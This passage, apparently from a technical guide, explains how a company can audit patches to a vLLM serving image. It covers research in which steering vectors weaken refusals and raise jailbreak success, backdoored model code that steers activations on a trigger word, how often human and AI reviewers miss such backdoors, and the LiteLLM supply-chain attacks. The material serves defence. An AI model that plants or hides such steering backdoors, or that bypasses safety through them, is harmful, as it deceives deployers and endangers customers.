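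*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 harmful requests that all of them refused without steering. Even steering in random directions raised the compliance rate from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Steering towards recognisable, harmless concepts had a similar effect. The researchers counted incoherent replies as safe, so such replies do not explain the increase.

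In the same study, one model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point at a setting that weakened its refusals. A company that checked a steering patch only with a knowledge test would probably approve it. Testing a handful of harmful requests might not help much either, because a concept that got a model to comply with one request often failed on others.

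Steering can have a much larger effect when an attacker also words the request cleverly. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For plainly worded harmful requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests used simple, well-known attack wording, some vectors raised the success rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Steering can therefore make a model either safer or less safe, and the name of the steered trait did not reliably predict which would happen.

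The case closest to the company's situation is a patch meant to make replies easier to process. For example, an engineer might propose steering the model towards answering in JSON, a structured text format that the shop's website can read. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change on three models in *Steering Externalities*. Two of the researchers, Ching-Yun Ko and Pin-Yu Chen, also maintain vLLM Hook.

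Steering towards JSON raised the share of valid output by 6 to 13 percentage points, as intended, but it also weakened refusals. Steering that made the models more willing to answer harmless questions weakened them too. The attackers in this study could only send messages, with no access to the steering. When they used programs that rewrite a harmful request until it succeeds, the success rate against steered models exceeded 80% in some tests.

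Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the first few tokens of a reply. Safety training teaches a model to open with a refusal when a request is harmful. Steering towards a format or a cooperative tone makes other openings more likely, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue. If they are right, the company could look for the problem simply by comparing the model's scores for the first few tokens of its replies to harmful requests, with and without the patch.

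Researchers agree less on whether a deployer could recognise a risky vector by inspecting it. In five of the six models that Li, Fastowski and colleagues studied, a vector's overlap with the model's internal representation of refusal explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on safety. Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect. But Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap in the harmful vectors they checked, and rejected overlap as the explanation for their harm. The two groups obtained their vectors by different methods, which may explain the disagreement. For now, a low overlap is not enough to show that a vector is safe.

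The company may still be able to reduce the damage by correcting a vector before using it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tested a vector meant only to shorten one model's replies and found that it also made attacks on the model more successful. Removing part of the vector reduced this effect and kept the replies short. The company would need to repeat the safety tests on its own model.

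A patch can also change behaviours other than refusal. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination and deception were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, while attempts to impose complicated formatting rules often failed. For a shop assistant, a greater tendency to invent facts could do more harm than a weaker tendency to refuse.

These were all laboratory experiments on open-weight models, most of them small by current standards, and none involved a tampered serving image. They show that a change of this size can alter safety behaviour without changing the weights, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each patch and model.

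### Precision and attention

Some patches change the forward pass but are not meant to change any particular behaviour. They do the arithmetic differently, usually to gain speed or support new hardware, and the results differ because computers store numbers with limited precision.

The common 16-bit format bf16 can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Suppose two tokens have scores of 20.03 and 20.05. In a 32-bit format the scores remain distinct, and the model picks the second token. In bf16 both become 20.0, and the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. Adding numbers in a different order can also change which of two close scores is higher. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the reply may differ as well. Usually the change is harmless, as when the customer reads "You have 30 days to return it" instead of "You can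 return it within 30 days".

The company's own hardware fix replaces a function in the forward pass, so it is supposed to change the scores. An unpatched engine on the same type of GPU gives wrong results, so it can't serve as the baseline. The company instead compares the patched engine's scores with those from the official engine on another type of GPU, where the function works properly. It expects the scores to agree apart from small rounding differences. A large difference, or one that appears only on certain requests, needs another explanation.

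Patches to attention can do more specific damage, such as limiting how far back in a conversation the model can look. If the limit were 2,000 tokens, the shop assistant would answer the laptop question correctly at the start of a conversation. Later on, the returns rule at the beginning of the prompt would be more than 2,000 tokens back, and the model might guess. Tests that use only short conversations would all pass. No one is known to have tampered with a model this way, but a legitimate optimisation could have the same effect, so the company also asks its test questions at the end of long conversations.

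Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a related fault in a hosted service, in which some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Those servers were configured for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). Short requests sent to them received worse replies.

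At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent more short requests to long-context servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

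Even without patches, a deployer may run several copies of a model with different settings. Testing one copy would then not show how the model behaves for a customer whose requests go to another.

### Choosing the next token

The sampler converts the scores into probabilities. In the standard formula, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding a number b to one token's score multiplies the odds of that token by exp(b / T). Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives "30" a probability of 99% and "14" a probability of 1%. A patch that adds 5 to the score for "14" multiplies its odds by about 148 and raises its probability to about 60%. At a temperature of zero, where the sampler always takes the highest score, the server would answer 14 every time.

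A patch at the sampling stage can forbid a word, favour a product's name or change how random the replies are, without a steering vector or hidden instruction and without altering the scores from the forward pass. Operators also make such changes for good reasons, as with guided decoding. If the company records the scores before the patched code runs, it can check at zero temperature whether the sampler chose the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the sampler sometimes picks an unlikely token by chance, so the company has to repeat the request many times and count how often each token appears.

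The other two faults in Anthropic's postmortem arose while its hosted models were choosing tokens. On 25 August 2025, the company deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply to an English prompt might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

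The remaining fault began with an earlier patch. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and it added a workaround. The token was dropped because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, and this mismatch in precision could produce different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed.

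The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the highest-scoring tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

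Removing a patch can change a model's behaviour as much as adding one. When vLLM releases its own fix for the faulty function that the company's plugin corrects, the company will want to delete the plugin. It should compare the scores again before doing so.

Anthropic's checks before deployment missed all three faults, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The test results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Because the symptoms differed between platforms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company running one 8-billion-parameter model has far less traffic and far fewer staff than Anthropic had, so it can't assume that customer complaints will help it find a faulty patch quickly.

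### Parsing and filtering the output

The engine turns tokens into text and checks where to stop. It may also separate the model's reasoning from its answer, or extract a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something. Some operators add a filter that blocks unsuitable replies.

A patch at this stage could replace "30" with "14" after the model had correctly chosen "30". The prompt tokens, scores and chosen tokens would match those of an unpatched engine. Plugins already use this stage for ordinary purposes. For example, vLLM-lens intercepts each response before it reaches the client and attaches the hidden states the user asked for. To detect a substitution, the company converts the recorded tokens back into text with a separate copy of the tokenizer and compares the result with what the customer received.

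Mistakes introduced at this stage can look like mistakes by the model. Suppose a developer sets the engine to end a reply at the first blank line, to keep replies short. The model writes one paragraph about the 30-day rule and would have written a second saying that the shop doesn't take back opened software. The customer receives only the first paragraph, which reads like a complete answer.

Tool calls carry a higher risk because another program acts on them. If the shop lets the model issue refunds, a patched parser could change the amount or the account number in a call that the model had written correctly. The model's tokens would look normal, so the company would have to compare them with the call that the refund program received. In the AgentDojo tests with altered templates, the model itself made the harmful calls, so a record of its tokens would show them. An attack through the parser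 is possible, though nobody is known to have used one on a serving engine.

A patch that disables a filter is hard to notice because most replies look the same whether or not the filter is running. To check the filter, the company has to send it text that it should block. The company can do this without the model by passing prepared examples directly to the filter.

Many patches, such as FlashHead and vLLM-lens, act at several of these stages. The company therefore lists every function that a patch replaces and notes which stage each belongs to. Its hardware fix replaces only one function, in the forward pass. If the comparison shows different prompt tokens, or text that does not match the chosen tokens, something other than the fix must be responsible, and the company keeps the server offline until someone identifies it.

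## Auditing a patch and what review misses

When the company's tests show an unexplained difference, the results help narrow the cause to a stage of the engine but not to a file. To find the file, reviewers compare the whole serving image with the official vLLM image it was built from and read whatever differs. Reviewers also do this before the first deployment, because a patch that acts only on certain requests may pass every test.

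### Comparing the image with the official one

The reviewers fetch the official image by the digest the company recorded when it built its own, since a tag might now point to a newer release. The official image is a good reference partly because its code has been tested. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026) describes unit tests for each proposed change, followed by performance benchmarks and accuracy evaluations meant to catch silent failures. Those tests did not cover the company's patch.

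Next, the reviewers unpack both images into directories without starting them, since starting Python could run the code they are looking for. They list every file in each image with its path, permissions and hash, then compare the two lists. If the lower layers of the company's image have the same digests as the official image's layers, any differences must be in the layer the company added, and there will be few of them. A ready-made image from another publisher may have all its files merged into one layer, in which case the reviewers have to compare every file.

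They then sort the differences into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Python files | Read the changed lines beside the official version |
| Compiled code | Libraries, GPU kernels, Python bytecode | Rebuild it from source |
| Configuration | Chat templates, the image's default variables and start-up command | Compare each value |
| Start-up files | `.pth` and `.start` files, entrypoint scripts, plugin entry points | Ask for a reason for each one |

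Bytecode, the compiled copy Python saves of each source file it loads, is easy to overlook. By default, Python reuses this copy if the size and modification time recorded in it match the source file's, so someone could alter only the compiled copy. The reviewers delete the saved bytecode from the image so that Python compiles the source again when the server starts.

The company's list should contain the plugin's source files and the record that declares its entry point. The plugin is written entirely in Python, so a changed compiled library would not belong on the list, and the reviewers would reject the image until someone explained the change.

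The next step is to trace each replaced function to the code that calls it. Reviewers can start by searching for the function's name, but they also need to check which version each caller uses. When one Python file imports a function by name from another, it keeps its own reference to that function, so if a patch later replaces the function in the original file, the importing file still uses the old one. *How to monkey patch vLLM correctly?*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes an attempt to replace an attention function from inside the code that creates a GPU worker, which had no effect. An old reference is one possible cause.

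Finally, the reviewers record why each change is needed, which models and hardware it affects, and when the company can remove it.

### A patch file with its own warnings

vLLM-Omni, an extension of vLLM for models that produce images, audio or video, shows what such a record can look like. vLLM lists a module called "patch" among the extension's parts. The conference slides *Lights, Camera, Inference! Video Generation as a Service With VLLM Omni* explain that, for now, everything the extension changes in vLLM "gets monkey patched" in that file, `vllm_omni/patch.py`.

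One patch is for HunyuanImage-3.0, whose image tokens must attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. vLLM allows this only for models on an internal list, which does not include HunyuanImage-3.0. In one version of the file, the developers explain in comments why they need the patch, why they could not make the change in the model's own code, and which single model it affects. They also warn that the patch will break if vLLM removes the property it replaces or turns that property into an ordinary method, and say what vLLM would have to add before they could delete the patch.

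A check below the patch confirms that the replacement is in place. If it is not, the extension stops with an error, because the model might otherwise run with the wrong kind of attention. But the check is a Python assertion, and Python skips assertions if someone sets the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE`. The reviewers would need to add that variable to their inventory.

The developers did not document or protect every patch in the file so carefully:

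| Change | Where it acts | What happens if vLLM or another library renames the code it patches |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for HunyuanImage-3.0 | Forward pass | The extension stops with an error |
| Position settings for the model GLM-Image | Forward pass | Python skips the patch without a message if the class is missing |
| Memory layout before some 8-bit multiplications | Forward pass | Python skips the patch without a message if the class is missing |
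| A fallback chat template for Qwen3-Omni | Assembling the prompt | Python skips the patch without a message |
| Rules for clearing old statistics | Statistics | vLLM would ignore the new function, but the log would still record the patch |

The same file replaces seven classes in every already-loaded Python module whose name contains "vllm". This deals with the old references described above, but exactly what the patch changes depends on which modules were loaded when it ran. Reviewers can't determine that from the file alone, so they have to examine a running process.

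Other software adds further patches. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.vllm_omni.utils* first applies an existing patch to vLLM, then a second set for vLLM-Omni. Together they let the engine accept LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, directly from memory. The code marks the patching as finished before it applies either set. If the first attempt failed partway and the calling program caught the error, a second attempt would do nothing. The reviewers therefore record the order of the patches and test them both separately and together.

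VeOmni, a framework for training models, avoids some of this work. Its *Modeling Code Generation (patchgen)* criticises runtime monkey patching as hard to debug and dependent on the order of the patches, and proposes generating the modified code in advance. A reviewer could then compare the generated file with the original, as they would with any other source file.

### Replaced files under an old version number

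Many operators identify an engine by its version number, but that number can stay the same after someone replaces the engine's files. One example is a draft change to Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines. In *Test vllm's CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES fix*, labeled "DO NOT MERGE", jeffreywang88 applies a proposed fix for vLLM's GPU selection to version 0.23.0. Two image build files then copy 21 of the resulting Python files over an existing installation of that version.

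Copying patched files into an image is a sensible way to test a fix before its release. But Python's package installer, pip, reads the version number from a separate metadata directory, which the copying doesn't change. Anyone who used pip to check the image's vLLM version would still see 0.23.0.

The file comparison finds all 21 replacements. A reviewer without the official image can use the official vLLM package instead, which includes a list of its files and their hashes. They should take the list from a fresh download, because someone who replaces files in an image can also edit the list inside it.

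The reviewers would also want to know which source the files came from. The description of the Ray change names a branch, and developers can add code to a branch at any time. If the build file used only the branch name, two builds a week apart could contain different patches under the same version number. The company avoids this by specifying an exact commit, a fixed state of the source code, in its build files.

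### Code that is not in the files

Comparing files can't show whether a monkey patch is in effect, so the company starts a test copy of its server and runs a script inside each process. For every function in vLLM, the script prints the file its code came from. Any function whose code comes from outside vLLM's directory is a replacement, and this server should have exactly one.

The function's name is not enough for this check, because programmers often use a standard Python tool that gives a wrapper the name and module of the function inside it. The file name can also be false, because a program that creates code while running can label it with any file name. A stronger check compares the compiled instructions of each function with those in a process started from the official image. Hostile code in the same process could still interfere with the script. To avoid that, the company would have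 to read the process's memory from outside with a debugger, which takes much longer.

Mounted files, launch arguments and environment variables also lie outside the image. Docker's `inspect` command prints a container's mounts, variables and start-up command. The company saves this output with the results of the file comparison and hashes the mounted files separately. If the image contains several patches and a variable selects among them, the reviewers have to read all of them, including those currently off. Removing the unused ones is usually less work.

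### Compiled code and builds that never match

Some patches include compiled libraries or GPU kernels. A reviewer can see that such a file has changed but can't read it as they would read Python. It is best to get the source, review it, and compile it on a machine the company controls. If the supplier won't provide the source, the company has to trust the supplier or do without the patch. Tools that turn compiled code back into something readable can help, though tests of AI reviewers that use them have had discouraging results.

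Recompiling the source may not show whether an image was altered, because two unaltered builds of the same source can differ. A compiler may record the time or a directory name, and a packaging tool may store files in a different order. The company builds its image twice from the same commit and compares the results. Files that match in both builds should also match in the image it plans to deploy. For files that differ, the reviewers unpack any archives and look at what changed. A different timestamp is harmless, but the reviewers need to find out why any instructions in a GPU kernel differ.

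This method covers the company's own additions. Rebuilding the entire official image would take far more work, so the company relies mostly on vLLM's digest and signed provenance for that part.

### Bills of materials and malware scanners

Many organisations ask suppliers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program with details such as their names, versions and suppliers. They use it mainly to find components with known vulnerabilities. Studies of SBOM tools usually measure whether the list includes every component (completeness) and whether the details are right (accuracy). *ORCA* (2025), a study of container images, makes this distinction and cites earlier work showing that containers can download packages from the internet.

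Current tools fall short on both measures. Naiakshina (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, examined popular generators, including Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, and found that none covered every way a component can enter a program. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that the SBOMs GitHub generates automatically lack supplier information and often exact versions, so vulnerability tools must either report too many problems or ignore affected components. Even good lists may not work together. Bufalino and Blaise (2025), in *SBOMproof*, found that inconsistent formats prevent reliable vulnerability detection across tools for container images.

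Even a complete and accurate package list would not solve the company's problem, because the list for the Ray test image could contain "vLLM 0.23.0" without showing that 21 files had been replaced. Some SBOM formats can include a hash for every file, which would help if the reader compared those hashes with the official ones. The list still would not show what a monkey patch does in memory or how a changed line affects the model's replies.

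Malware scanners look for known malicious code and for suspicious actions, such as stealing passwords. They make mistakes even with ordinary malware. In *Reversing at Scale*, Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) ran an AI-based analysis on 9,981 Apple programs that had just reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. The analysis found several cases of malware that no engine had flagged and helped identify 30 files that engines had flagged wrongly. A patch that raises the score of one word gives a scanner even less to detect, because it steals nothing and contacts no outside server. Poisoned chat templates passed Hugging Face's scanners for much the same reason.

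### How often reviewers find a planted backdoor

The experiment closest to the company's situation, reported in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), tested people reading Python code. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners received clean and backdoored versions of the files that define two models. In the backdoored versions, extra code steered the model's activations when a chosen word appeared in the input. This code affected 1 to 1.5% of each file and imitated the style of the surrounding code.

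The participants first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, without any warning about backdoors. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. No one raised a security concern. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found one of the two backdoors, and the other 13 found neither. Several participants marked harmless code as suspicious.

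Ten of the participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. Briglia and colleagues treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as a detection rate for reviewers in general. The company's reviewers would have more time and would know which version was official, so they could concentrate on the changed lines. But the participants received only the relevant files, while a real reviewer first has to find them in a large image.

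Automated reviewers have done better on other kinds of code. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes a system at the software company Datadog in which a language model reads every proposed code change. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and looks for unusual new behaviour. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents compiled programs and reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports later results from the same benchmark.

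| Reviewer | Material | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned practitioners (Briglia and colleagues) | Python model files | 1 of 28 | Several people flagged harmless code |
| Datadog's system (Lamb and colleagues) | Proposed code changes | At least 87% | 0.03% |
| Lily (Kokkonis and colleagues) | Single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily (Kokkonis and colleagues) | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
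| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Quesma) | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting (Quesma) | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |

The 87% figure is calculated from Datadog's claim of more than 93.5% balanced accuracy; Datadog does not publish it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes found and the share of harmless changes passed. Even if the system passed every harmless change, it would have to find at least 87% of the malicious ones to reach 93.5%. The 0.03% false-alarm rate probably comes from everyday use, because the test set contained only hundreds of changes, and a single false alarm in a set that small would normally give a rate above 0.1%. Datadog reported these results itself, and it sells the product.

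The low false-alarm rate still matters. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week, so a rate of 0.03% means about three false alarms. Early prototypes had a rate above 10%, which would have meant about a thousand false alarms a week.

### Why the best results may not carry over

Lily relies on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm only if an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that is absent from its usual behaviour and that the old version does not produce on the same input. In one test, Lily found a historical backdoor in the file server vsFTPd that opened a command shell when a username contained ":)". It narrowed the affected release's 1,407 lines of changes down to seven.

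Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must use system calls, because a program needs them for all contact with the outside world. That makes sense for backdoors that give an intruder access to a machine. But an inference engine already sends text to customers, so a patch that makes it send "14 days" instead of "30 days" can use exactly the same system calls, and Lily would have nothing new to detect. Lily could still catch an engine patch that also opened a shell or read a password file, but only if its generated inputs reached the patched code. In the researchers' tests, those inputs reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average.

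Datadog's system reads the code itself, so in principle it could detect a patch that alters a model's replies. But its published successes involve other signs, such as disguised code, stolen credentials and misleading commit messages. A steering patch needs none of these and looks much like legitimate research software.

The results for compiled programs are weaker to begin with. Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide their backdoors, and they left out Go programs because the free tools handled them badly. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that a web server's library could run shell commands and traced this to the backdoor within five minutes. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function that ran an attacker's commands but dismissed it as a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

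Nearly all these programs were network servers for ordinary processors, and the benchmark included no GPU kernels. A changed constant in a kernel would be less obvious than a shell command. The newest model in Quesma's table is GPT-5.4, so the results do not show what later models can do. The false-alarm rate of 0% is less reassuring than it looks because the benchmark has only 33 tasks.

False alarms are a good reason to compare files with the official image before asking an AI to read them. Suppose an image contains 200 compiled libraries and one is malicious. At Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's detection and false-alarm rates, a search of all 200 would produce about 34 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of finding the malicious one. If 197 of the libraries match the official image, the AI and human reviewers can focus on the other three.

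Briglia and colleagues also tried a detector that ignores the code and watches the model's activations. It measures how similar the hidden state after each layer is to the one before:

cos(h₀, h₁), cos(h₁, h₂), …, cos(h₃₁, h₃₂)

This is the sequence for a model with 32 layers, such as the company's. The detector learns what the sequence usually looks like on clean inputs and flags sequences that differ, since steering at one layer tends to disturb the pattern. It caught 92.4% of triggered requests on one model and all of them on the other, while wrongly flagging 9.93% and 2.6% of ordinary requests, respectively. If the shop's server received 10,000 ordinary requests a day, even the lower rate would produce about 260 false alarms daily.

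The detector only works when a request triggers the backdoor, so it cannot show in advance that a patch is safe. The company also has to train it on a clean engine. If that engine had a steering patch that was always active, the detector would classify steering as normal.

### One bad patch among many good ones

The more an operator changes, the easier it is to hide something. A patch that copies a whole vLLM class to alter ten lines can give a reviewer hundreds of lines to read. Lamb and colleagues found that large changes also made their AI reviewer less accurate. They now split a large change into pieces, have the AI reviewer judge each one, and treat the whole change as malicious if it flags any piece as malicious. This method could miss a backdoor whose condition is in one piece and whose effect is in another.

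The company instead divides the work by purpose, so each patch fixes one problem and has its own package. If a patch contains a copied class, the reviewers compare the copy with the same class in the same vLLM release, which leaves only the altered lines to review.

They also warn whoever reads those lines that a backdoor may be present. The experiment with practitioners suggests that a warning alone is not enough, so they ask specific questions about what the code reads and stores. A fix for a faulty numerical operation needs the numbers it operates on. It has no obvious need for the customer's words, the customer's identity or the date, so any condition that depends on these requires an explanation. A stored list of 4,096 numbers also requires one, because that is the length of a steering vector for this model.

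Finally, the reviewers run the official engine without the patch on the affected type of GPU to check whether the fault still occurs. If the results are now correct, the company deletes the patch.

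## Deciding whether to admit an image

Once the reviewers approve an image, the company has to make sure its servers run that exact image. It also has to decide how far to trust the next release from vLLM or any other supplier. Digests, locked dependencies, signatures, build provenance and cluster rules help, but an image can pass several of these checks and still be malicious.

Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 show where the gaps are. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from applications to model providers or to inference engines such as vLLM. The reported malware stole credentials and did not alter a model. The attacks are still relevant to the company because they put malicious code into official releases of widely used AI software, and an attacker could try the same methods on an engine.

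### Digests and locked dependencies

The company's launch command names its image by digest, so moving a tag cannot change what the server runs. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), four LiteLLM tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to a malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC on 21 October. Any server that downloaded "latest" during that time received the malware, but servers that named the previous image by digest kept using it.

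Locking dependencies does the same for the packages that go into an image. A lock file lists the exact version of every package and, ideally, a hash of every file. The hashes matter because PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lets a publisher add new files to an existing version. With the `--require-hashes` option, pip rejects any file whose hash is not in the lock file.

Download figures suggest that pinning versions protected many LiteLLM users. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package in the 101 minutes before PyPI quarantined it. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, an average of roughly 230,000 every 101 minutes. If downloads continued at that rate, about four in five were of other versions, probably in part because lock files specified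 them.

Neither control protects someone who is updating. An engineer who looked up the digest of "latest" at noon on 21 October and pinned it would have pinned the malicious image.

### The scanner that nobody had pinned

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account on 19 March. The group published a malicious version of Trivy and changed 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub build pipelines.

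LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the latest version of the Trivy scanner during its builds, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. A malicious version of the scanner copied the pipeline's credentials, and on 24 March the attackers used them to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI. Both versions contained malware in LiteLLM's server code. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, so its malware ran whenever Python started. The advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) lists SSH keys and credentials for Git and Docker among the malware's targets.

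A mistake in the malware helped expose it. As Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains, the code in the .pth file started another Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. A user named McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

The official LiteLLM Docker image was not affected. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image was built with pinned dependencies and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. However, LiteLLM had not pinned the version of the scanner that ran in its pipeline.

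The company also pins its build tools, by digest or by commit, and limits what each tool can access. A vulnerability scanner doesn't need a credential that can publish packages, so the company runs it in a separate job without one.

### What a signature proves

Cosign, a tool from the open-source Sigstore project, signs an image's digest and stores the signature in the registry. In the simplest arrangement, the publisher signs with a private key and the deployer checks the signature with the matching public key. The deployer must get that public key from somewhere an attacker can't easily change.

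Cosign can also sign without a long-lived key. The person or build pipeline signing the image proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate valid for only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The deployer then checks that the certificate names the expected person or pipeline, since otherwise anyone with a supported account could sign an image that passed.

A valid signature shows that a particular key or identity signed this exact image. It does not show that anyone read the code.

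LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, signing was meant to protect users even if someone published with stolen credentials, altered an image in the registry or moved a tag. The project also planned to replace its stored PyPI credential with short-lived ones. These are reasonable responses to the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded packages from outside the release pipeline, but in October the attackers used the pipeline itself.

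### A malicious release with a genuine signature

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. LiteLLM published the analysis on 23 October, and The Vanguard USA quotes further details from it. The team noticed the exposed keys and marked them for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental agent platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner.

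The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, and obtained two other engineers' tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) independently reported such workflows. Early news reports said the tokens came from the gateway's logs, but LiteLLM later warned that some of its first statements were wrong and named the 23 October analysis as the authoritative account.

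Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, reports that the team had widened release rights that week so two engineers could deliver bug fixes daily. The attacker used the owner's token to turn off branch protection, which restricts changes to important code, and replaced the release workflow. The new workflow took its source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. The attacker approved the release with a second stolen token and deleted the workflow logs with a third account.

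LiteLLM's pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The image's signature would have passed verification because the project's own pipeline had made it, so the attacker did not need to steal the signing key.

LiteLLM replaced that key on 23 October. A week later it published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why its hardening after March failed to prevent the second attack. Since 15 November it has signed new releases without a stored key. This leaves no key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still obtain a valid certificate. The public log may be the larger benefit, because an attacker who deletes a project's workflow logs cannot delete Sigstore's record of the signature.

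A signature also remains mathematically valid after the publisher withdraws the image. If a deployer had saved a copy of the malicious image and still trusted the old key, the copy would pass the signature check. The company therefore keeps a list of blocked digests and checks it before checking signatures.

The October malware could have done more than steal passwords. According to Help Net Security, a second component repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for the address of a server, so that it could download more Python code from there and run it. The file was empty when researchers looked at it on 21 October. If an operator had installed LiteLLM in the same Python environment as vLLM, this component would also have started with the engine. Any code it downloaded might then have been able to replace the engine's functions, though nobody reported this happening.

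### Build provenance and one hyphen

Build provenance records which source and build process produced an image. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines three levels of build provenance. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so someone who edits a build script cannot forge the record.

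The deployer still has to compare the build record with what they expected. Help Net Security reports that build records for the malicious LiteLLM image listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm. A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but a program that required the exact name BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image.

This check works only if the attacker can't choose the name in the record. If a build script supplies the name, anyone who can edit the script can enter the genuine one. If the build service supplies it, the record may name the repository that contains the workflow, but the code may have come from somewhere else. LiteLLM ran its releases from a private repository, so such a record might have looked normal. The company therefore checks both the workflow and the source, including the commit of each.

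Accurate provenance would not have been enough if the attacker had put the malware in the genuine repository, which the owner's token would have allowed. But the official source for version 1.107.0 stayed clean. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the attacker left the application's code alone and added three files to the package: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. Comparing the package with its source would have revealed all three. A reviewer would have had good reason to reject `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py` by name alone, because they are start-up files and a gateway has no obvious need for them.

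### Signing the model files

The company's weights are not part of its image, so a signature on the image does not cover them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model's directory and signs the list of hashes with either an ordinary key or a Sigstore identity. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the configuration, the chat template and any Python code that comes with the model.

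When the company verifies the signature, the tool recomputes the hashes and reports any file changed, removed or added since signing. How far the company can rely on the result depends on who signed. If a volunteer altered a chat template and then signed the file containing it, the signature would still be valid. A valid signature also doesn't show how the publisher trained the model.

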